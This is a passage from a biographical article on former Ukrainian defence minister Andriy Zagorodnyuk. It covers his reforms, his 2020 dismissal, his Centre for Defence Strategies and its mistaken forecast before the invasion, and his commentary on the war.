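Some of this had started by the time he left. The government had approved a three-year production plan that many experts praised, and the ministry had begun to declassify procurement, according to Myroniuk, Sorokin and colleagues in *These are the 10 ministers ousted in Ukraine’s Cabinet shakeup*. The ministry had also made a small first trial purchase through NATO's procurement agency. Zagorodnyuk's reform office had been working on the agreements two years earlier. He said Ukraine was paying more than foreign buyers.

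The main change required a new procurement law. The bill had passed its first reading, and Zagorodnyuk hoped Zelensky would sign it in February 2020, but parliament did not pass it until July. The defence review, which was meant to link purchases to threats, began in 2019, but Zelensky enacted its results only on 24 March 2020. Zagorodnyuk therefore laid much of the groundwork for the new system but left office before he could buy weapons under it.

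Anti-corruption campaigners generally approved of his approach. Taras Yemchura, an independent expert, told the newspaper that the situation had "significantly improved" and that he could recall no corruption scandal involving the ministry's leadership. Tregub, who then headed NAKO, said the ministry had set up working groups on its five greatest corruption risks and invited outside experts to join. She added that many people inside the system were resisting. Their approval is evidence that the ministry had become more open. The absence of scandals is weaker evidence, because five months was a short time for one to emerge.

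### Pay, careers and housing

Zagorodnyuk took office when thousands of soldiers and officers were leaving the armed forces. The forces signed nearly 34,000 new contracts in 2019, but almost a tenth of their 250,000 personnel left. He said the ministry had studied why and found that people "do not get what they expected when they joined". Many could not tell where their careers were going, and many served under poor commanders. He set up a commission of veterans to inspect units, on the theory that an experienced inspector could spot an incompetent commander almost at once. The ministry would then push for a younger replacement.

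Zagorodnyuk can claim little credit for military pay rises. The Ministry of Defence of Ukraine reported an average rise of 30 per cent in 2019, but that year's budget predated his appointment. The monthly bonus for serving on the front line had reached UAH 17,000 in May, three months before he took office. Average pay for the main army posts was the same in 2020 as in 2019, so he apparently did not introduce a new pay scale. An ordinary gunner earned UAH 10,180 a month before bonuses, slightly less than the average Ukrainian salary. The next increase, a bonus for commanders in the war zone, came in July 2020, after he had left office.

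Housing was a harder problem still, with up to 45,000 people waiting for flats. Zagorodnyuk estimated that housing them would cost at least UAH 40 billion. The ministry had bought 200 flats in the two months before the interview, and at that rate it would have needed more than 37 years to clear the queue, even if nobody else had joined. He called instead for subsidised loans and higher rent compensation, which was close to what Glen Grant's team had recommended to the ministry several years earlier. At the start of 2021, 44,900 families were still in the queue.

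He also planned to rebuild Shyrokyi Lan, a training camp in the Mykolaiv region known for its terrible conditions, and to build two brigade bases in the Donbas, at Severodonetsk and Mariupol. These were partly meant to show that Ukraine could build to NATO standards. As with the food trials, he hoped a few working examples would make the rest easier to change, but he was not in office long enough to see them built.

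### Disengagement in Donbas

While the ministry worked on these reforms, Zelensky was trying to negotiate an end to the war. His policy included disengagement, the agreed withdrawal of Ukrainian and Russian-backed forces from selected points on the Donbas front. In 2019 the two sides pulled back at Stanytsia Luhanska, Zolote and Petrivske. At a summit in Paris that December, the leaders of Ukraine, Russia, Germany and France supported agreement on disengaging in three more areas by the end of March 2020.

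A pullback at one point can stop daily shooting and let civilians cross or repair their homes. Pulling back along a longer stretch of the front is riskier, because the army has to leave more trenches and strongpoints that it might not be able to retake. Critics of the policy feared that Russian-backed forces would move into the ground the army left.

Zagorodnyuk publicly defended negotiation. In late February 2020, according to a UNIAN summary, he explained the advantages of the Minsk agreements and said that an updated version could set out a different sequence of steps compatible with Ukrainian law. The order mattered because the existing agreement provided for local elections in the occupied areas before Ukraine regained full control of its border.

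He described his position on disengagement more fully a year after his dismissal, in the Kyiv Post's *Ex-Defense Minister Zagorodnyuk*. He said he had endorsed mutual withdrawals from some areas to make life easier for civilians, but had strongly opposed Russian proposals to withdraw along the whole 420-kilometre front. He said the president's office had agreed with him. This is his own recollection, but it fits his public defence of the Minsk agreements better than a rejection of all compromise would.

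### The dismissal

On 4 March 2020, parliament dismissed Prime Minister Oleksiy Honcharuk and, with him, his cabinet. In his speech that day, Zelensky complained about health care, welfare and the cost of utilities, and admitted that he did not have enough control over the heads of the law enforcement agencies. According to the Kennan Institute, five of the thirteen ministers proposed by the new prime minister, Denys Shmygal, had served under Honcharuk. The government's fall therefore allowed Zelensky to replace Zagorodnyuk but did not require it. News of possible successors had appeared the day before the vote.

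Parliament approved Andriy Taran, a retired lieutenant general, as Zagorodnyuk's successor with 285 votes, according to the military intelligence agency's notice *Verkhovna Rada of Ukraine Appointed Andrii Taran* (DI of Ukraine, 2020). Taran had left the army in 2016, so he met the legal requirement that the minister be a civilian. Zelensky never gave a specific reason for dismissing Zagorodnyuk.

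Sources in the president's office said Zagorodnyuk had "not showed his worth". Media reports had already described Zelensky as unhappy with the pace of military reform. The complaint had some basis, since the command split was late and most of the 11 improvements were still plans. But six months was a short time to judge him on those improvements, because he had promised to complete them by the end of 2020 and the most important ones needed votes in parliament or the president's signature.

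Other media reported a conflict with Andriy Yermak, who had become Zelensky's chief of staff in February. They said Yermak wanted further disengagement and, when Zagorodnyuk resisted, persuaded the president to remove him. The journalist Illia Ponomarenko wrote in *Ukraine lost its chance for civilian, business-minded defense minister* that multiple sources in the ministry insisted this was true. The approaching March deadline makes the story plausible, but the sources were anonymous and probably sympathetic to Zagorodnyuk.

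Zagorodnyuk did not confirm it. He told the Kyiv Post that he never dealt with Yermak over disengagement. He may have had reasons to be discreet, but his statement that the president's office shared his view of a full withdrawal counts against the simplest version of the story, though it does not rule out a dispute over smaller withdrawals.

Zagorodnyuk said Zelensky had come to believe that a military man should run the ministry in wartime. Zelensky's public statements give this some support, since he said that Taran would have the respect of the armed forces and that the army had already consented to his appointment. But this explains why he chose Taran better than why he replaced Zagorodnyuk, which may have had more to do with the president's office. Andriy Bohdan, the previous head of the office, had assembled the first cabinet, and the Kennan Institute thought Yermak, his successor,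 had reshaped it to suit his own way of working. A new chief of staff and a president who wanted a general would be enough to explain the dismissal, even without a quarrel over Donbas.

Taran closed the Reforms Project Office five weeks after he took over, with an order that the ministry dates to 10 April 2020. Ponomarenko reported that many officials whom Zagorodnyuk had supported were already gone.

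## The Centre for Defence Strategies, wartime advice and fellowships

After his dismissal, Zagorodnyuk kept working on defence reform from outside the ministry, with several of the same people. In 2020 he co-founded the Centre for Defence Strategies, the Kyiv think tank he still chairs. A year after leaving office, he told the Kyiv Post that he had no plans to seek public office again. He hoped the Centre would one day become a Ukrainian version of the RAND Corporation, a research organisation that works for the American government.

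The Centre has even less formal power than the reform office had, since it can only publish reports and ask for meetings. But no minister can close it the way Taran closed the reform office.

### Founders, staff and funding

The Centre for Defence Strategies says it began work in 2020, and it published a long report on the Black Sea that December. It launched publicly in February 2021, when Ukrinform's *Center for Defense Strategies set up in Ukraine* (2021) listed its board members. Two of them, Alina Frolova and Oleksiy Martsenyuk, had been deputy defence ministers in 2019 and 2020. Frolova, a communications specialist who also works on Black Sea security, is now deputy chairman. Martsenyuk came from investment management and works on state assets.

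Alexander Khara, a diplomat, is the Centre's executive director. The Centre lists him as an adviser to the defence minister in 2020, while *Oleksandr Khara*, a profile by the London defence institute RUSI, calls him an "assistant". Zagorodnyuk was minister for only the first two months of that year, so Khara may also have worked for Taran.

Other staff came from lower down in the ministry, according to the Centre for Defence Strategies. Arthur Pereverziev had spent five years in the reform office and led the state's project to reform arms procurement. Oleksii Pavliuchyk had been deputy chief of the ministry's strategic planning department. The board also includes foreigners: Wesley Clark, who commanded NATO forces in the Kosovo war; William Taylor, a former American ambassador to Ukraine; Neville Bolt, a professor at King's College London; and Phil Jones, the British adviser who had worked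 alongside the reform office.

The Centre describes its founders only as a group, so it is not clear who founded it with Zagorodnyuk. A seat on the first board does not prove that someone was a founder. The funding is also unclear. A disclaimer in the December 2020 report mentions sponsors without naming them, and the Centre's descriptions of its work give no budget. This matters because the Centre presents its expertise as impartial. Its staff know the ministry well, but many of them are judging reforms they designed.

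### What the Centre produces

Much of the Centre for Defence Strategies' early work continued what Zagorodnyuk had left unfinished. The reform office's core team had drawn up the framework behind the 2020 defence procurement law. The Centre then published a study explaining the law and how to move to the new system, and its staff worked on the detailed regulations the law still needed.

The Centre also addressed the housing queue, which it put at 46,000 people. It pointed out that the ministry held hundreds of thousands of hectares of land and many state enterprises, much of which served no defence purpose. It argued that managing these assets better could house most of the people in the queue within several years. This estimate was far more optimistic than the pace of housing purchases in early 2020 would suggest, and it depended on the ministry giving up property that had long been a source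 of illegal income for some officials.

The Black Sea report, *Штормове попередження* (Storm Warning, 2020), was the Centre's first large original study. In his foreword, Zagorodnyuk wrote that most Ukrainians knew about the occupation of Crimea and part of the Donbas but not about the loss of control at sea. By his figures, Ukraine had lost control of 100,000 of its 137,000 square kilometres of waters, more than twice the area of the occupied land. Metal and grain exports depended on the ports, so Russia could badly damage the economy without landing troops.

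The paper argued that conventional forecasting could not cope with the number of methods Russia used, from naval exercises that closed shipping lanes to nuclear threats. It proposed a "scenario constructor" instead, in which an analyst would start with events and conditions that might prompt Moscow to act, match them with possible Russian aims, and build scenarios from the combinations. It also warned that Russia's preference for non-military methods did not rule out a direct armed attack.

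In a Ukrainian debate over the navy, Zagorodnyuk's team favoured beginning with a "mosquito fleet" of small boats, because Ukraine was short of time, money and shipyards. Others wanted to start building corvettes, which are small warships, straight away. The war has mostly supported the team's preference for small, cheap boats. Ukraine later forced Russia's Black Sea Fleet out of the western Black Sea without a large navy of its own, though it did so mainly with missiles and uncrewed boats.

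The Centre presented the report to parliamentary committees, NATO representatives and partner countries' militaries, and has kept writing for officials since then. In April 2024 the Crimea Platform Expert Network's *Forging the new Black Sea Security Architecture* offered governments recommendations for a conference on the region. Frolova coordinates the network's security work, and the Odessa Journal reported that she and Zagorodnyuk chaired discussions at the conference. For a wider audience, the Centre has published a daily brief on the war, a digest of military justice and a podcast that Frolova hosts.

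### Criticism of Taran's ministry

Zagorodnyuk made his sharpest public criticism of his successor in the same Kyiv Post interview. "We're seeing now the worst crisis of civilian control of the military since 2014," he said. He complained that the military had closed itself off from society and that relations between the ministry and the top command had never been so difficult.

As an example of the second problem, Zagorodnyuk cited a legal dispute between Taran and Khomchak, the Commander-in-Chief, over their powers to let military aircraft carry cargo for private contractors. He blamed the dispute on vague rules about where a minister's authority ended and a general's began. He also thought a retired general serving as minister was likely to make such rivalry worse, particularly one who still wore uniform on visits to the war zone, and that soldiers should never be unsure who their most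 senior military leader was.

Zagorodnyuk was hardly neutral, since Taran had replaced him. But he blamed the ministry's design more than Taran's character, and many other defence specialists were complaining about the ministry at the time. His criticism also applied to the divided command he had helped prepare, under which a civilian minister could have faced a similar dispute.

He was less convincing about NATO. He called civilian control the alliance's "only uncompromising requirement" and said that without it, Ukraine's hopes of a Membership Action Plan in 2021 were groundless. NATO did not offer the plan that year. But every ally must agree to admit a new member, and several were reluctant to accept a country already fighting Russia. A better-run ministry would probably not have changed their minds.

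### The forecast before the invasion

The Centre made its best-known misjudgement in late January 2022, when Russia was massing troops around Ukraine. *How likely is large-scale war in Ukraine?*, by Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and Pavliuchyk, concluded that a full-scale attack "capturing most or all of Ukraine in the near future seems unlikely". They extended this judgement to the whole of 2022 but promised to update it if new data emerged.

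Their reasoning was mainly military. They counted about 127,000 Russian servicemen near the border, in Crimea and in the occupied Donbas, and thought an invasion would need several hundred thousand. An army preparing for one would also build up strategic reserves, staff field hospitals and test its wartime command system. On 23 January they saw too little of this, so they ruled out a large operation for at least two or three weeks.

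The political argument was that Russia could not hold any territory it took. Many Ukrainians had combat experience and would resist, while sanctions and isolation would make the war "politically suicidal for the Kremlin". They therefore thought Vladimir Putin would avoid it if he was still thinking rationally. They mainly expected cyberattacks and disinformation, and considered heavier fighting in the Donbas or a naval blockade quite possible.

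Zagorodnyuk sounded more worried in early February, in an interview in the Irish Times' *Russia has enough troops ready to take Kyiv*. He called the situation "pretty dire" and said Russia could now seize any Ukrainian city, with Kyiv his main concern. But he still saw neither the 200,000 troops he thought a full invasion required nor any political outcome that would make one worthwhile.

On 12 February, as American officials were naming the 16th as a possible invasion date, Zagorodnyuk, Frolova and colleagues (2022) published an update in *Can Ukraine really be invaded?*. The Russian force had grown to about 147,000 personnel, including 87 battalion tactical groups, which are mixed units of several hundred soldiers each. They said this was enough in theory to attack Kyiv, but that Russia would suffer huge losses and could not control a city of over three million people. Their overall assessment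 had not changed. They saw the American warnings partly as a way to restrain Putin by showing him that his plans were known.

Russia invaded twelve days later.

| Centre's judgement | What happened |
|---|---|
| No large operation for two or three weeks after 23 January | Correct: the invasion began after 32 days |
| Full-scale invasion unlikely in 2022 | Russia invaded on 24 February |
| Attack on Kyiv unlikely | Russian forces advanced on Kyiv from the first day |
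| Russia unable to hold Kyiv | Russia failed to take the city and withdrew from the area by early April |
| Massive bombing and missile strikes unrealistic | Russia devastated Mariupol and later bombarded the power grid |
| Russia might occupy Snake Island in the Black Sea | Russia took it on the first day |

The Centre's count of Russian forces was roughly accurate. American officials had reported 83 battalion groups a few days earlier and thought Russia wanted between 110 and 130 for a full invasion, or about 150,000 troops with support units. By 12 February the Centre's own total was almost at that level. The Centre and the Americans disagreed over how many troops Moscow would consider enough. The Centre worked out what a competent general would need to occupy Ukraine, saw that Russia did not have it, and concluded that Russia would probably not try. It was largely right about the military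 requirement, but Putin attacked anyway.

Zagorodnyuk had seen this possibility, telling an interviewer that an invasion made no sense unless Putin was "totally delusional" and had "his own understanding of reality". But even a leader who was not delusional could make the mistake of invading if he believed that Ukrainians would not fight very hard.

Many people in Kyiv made the same error. Ukraine's foreign minister, Dmytro Kuleba, also said in January that Russia had too few troops for a full-scale offensive. But *Parsing the Evidence*, Russia Matters' survey of analysts' views that month, listed Rob Lee of the Foreign Policy Research Institute among those who considered a large invasion likely. The Americans correctly predicted the invasion but wrongly thought Kyiv could fall within a couple of days.

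The Centre's practical advice was better than its forecast. In January it had called for giving Kyiv's defence the highest priority, preparing bridges for demolition, blocking the roads from the north and guarding possible landing sites. Russian airborne troops landed at Hostomel airport, just outside the capital, on the first morning of the invasion, and Ukrainian forces blew up bridges to slow the columns coming from Belarus. The advice would have left a commander fairly well prepared even if he believed the forecast, but a family deciding whether to leave Kyiv would have been worse off for reading the forecast.

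### Advisory work and outside posts

Zagorodnyuk is sometimes called an adviser to the Ukrainian government, but there is no known record of a formal appointment since 2022. RUSI says he advised Zelensky, which fits the post he held in the summer of 2019. A Lennart Meri Conference profile, updated in April 2026, also places his advisory work before his time as minister.

Ministers sometimes announce even unpaid advisers. In January 2025, for example, Defence Minister Rustem Umierov announced on Facebook that he had appointed former deputy prime minister Oleksandr Kubrakov as his adviser (Mazurenko, 2025, *Ukraine's defence minister appoints Deputy PM Kubrakov as his advisor*). Zagorodnyuk may well have advised officials informally, since he and his co-authors spoke to many of them for the February 2022 assessment. But such access is different from an official role and leaves little evidence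 of whether anyone took the advice.

His posts at other organisations are easier to establish, although their profiles do not give starting dates.

| Organisation | Position | Held by |
|---|---|---|
| Atlantic Council, Eurasia Center | Distinguished fellow | February 2023 |
| Carnegie Endowment, Russia and Eurasia Program | Nonresident scholar | April 2026 |
| Center for European Policy Analysis (CEPA) | Member, International Leadership Council | April 2026 |
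| Aerorozvidka | Member, supervisory council | April 2026 |

The first three organisations are think tanks in Washington. Fellows and nonresident scholars usually write articles, speak at events and brief officials while keeping their main job elsewhere, and a leadership council normally meets only occasionally. These mostly part-time affiliations give Zagorodnyuk an audience among Western policymakers, but no say over what Ukraine's army does.

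Zagorodnyuk sits on the supervisory council of Aerorozvidka, a Ukrainian non-governmental organisation that grew out of a volunteer group flying drones for the army in 2014. Carnegie's profile describes it as a leading organisation in unmanned systems. A supervisory council generally oversees managers without running daily work. His seat gives him a source of practical knowledge about drones and a reason to favour them.

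### His arguments about the war

Since the invasion, Zagorodnyuk has commented on the war regularly in the Ukrainian and foreign press. He bases his view of what Ukraine needs for its security on what he thinks Russia wants. In early 2023, he debated this with the Cold War historian Sergey Radchenko in the Spectator to mark a year of full-scale war (*‘For Ukrainians, this is a matter of survival’*). Zagorodnyuk said Russia was still pursuing its original goal of destroying Ukraine. If so, giving up territory would not satisfy Moscow, and a ceasefire would mostly give its army time to recover.

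Radchenko disagreed with him about Russia's objectives, the chance of a negotiated settlement, the meaning of victory and the future of Crimea. The main difficulty with Zagorodnyuk's position is that governments often settle for less than they wanted once their losses become too high. Russia had given up on taking Kyiv and retreated from the city of Kherson. But a retreat under fire is poor evidence of what Russia would do after several quiet years. The two Minsk agreements had not prevented the 2022 invasion, and Zagorodnyuk, who had publicly defended them as minister, had good reason to trust such deals less.

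In September 2024 he argued that the cautious approach of Ukraine's allies was meant to avoid escalation but might cause it. For example, when a government announces which weapons it will not send, Russia knows what it can do without facing them. If the government changes its mind a year later, Russia has had that time to move its depots and aircraft out of range.

Because Russia has nuclear weapons, misjudging its limits even once could be catastrophic. Sending new weapons gradually let Western governments watch how Moscow reacted. Russia did not use a nuclear weapon after Ukraine received Western tanks, longer-range missiles and F-16 fighters, which suggests that some of the caution was excessive, although sending everything at once might still have been riskier.

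By 2025 the Centre was also arguing against Western pessimism. *Is Ukraine Losing the War?*, which the Centre carried that January, argued that people who expected a Russian victory badly underestimated Ukraine's strengths. Michael Kofman, an American military analyst, was more guarded on the Centre's podcast a month later, saying that the worst had not happened but that Ukraine was in a difficult situation.

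A March 2025 piece on the Centre's site predicted that Europe's eastern border would remain tense indefinitely, even after a ceasefire, and called for new forms of collective defence. The site's summaries of the January and March pieces name no author, so they are better evidence of the Centre's outlook than of Zagorodnyuk's personal views, though the March argument follows naturally from his belief that Russia's aims had not changed. The argument's weakness is that a defence arrangement deters Russia only if its members are willing to fight, and Ukraine's partners had avoided promising that throughout the war.

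Zagorodnyuk's comments on technology drew largely on the failed counteroffensive of 2023. He told Fox News that Ukrainian troops faced about two million mines, in places only a few feet apart. Soldiers had to find or clear a path before moving, so even short advances were slow. Armoured vehicles are much less useful in such conditions because they depend on speed and cannot easily leave the cleared lane.

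Around the end of that year, in Euromaidan Press' *Ukraine’s 2023 counteroffensive*, he discussed how the war had entered uncharted territory and why Ukraine needed a million drones. The number makes more sense if drones are seen as ammunition, since a small attack drone costs a few hundred dollars and usually flies once. Both sides also use observation drones to watch the ground for miles behind the front, so they can see vehicles gathering for an attack and hit them before it starts.

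Drones cannot occupy a trench, and a million of them would not have solved Ukraine's shortage of infantry. Jamming can also cut the radio link between a drone and its pilot. Engineers have responded with drones that trail a fibre-optic cable, and with software that steers a drone over the last stretch once the pilot has chosen a target. Russia has adopted both, so Ukraine has had to keep changing its designs as well as building more drones.
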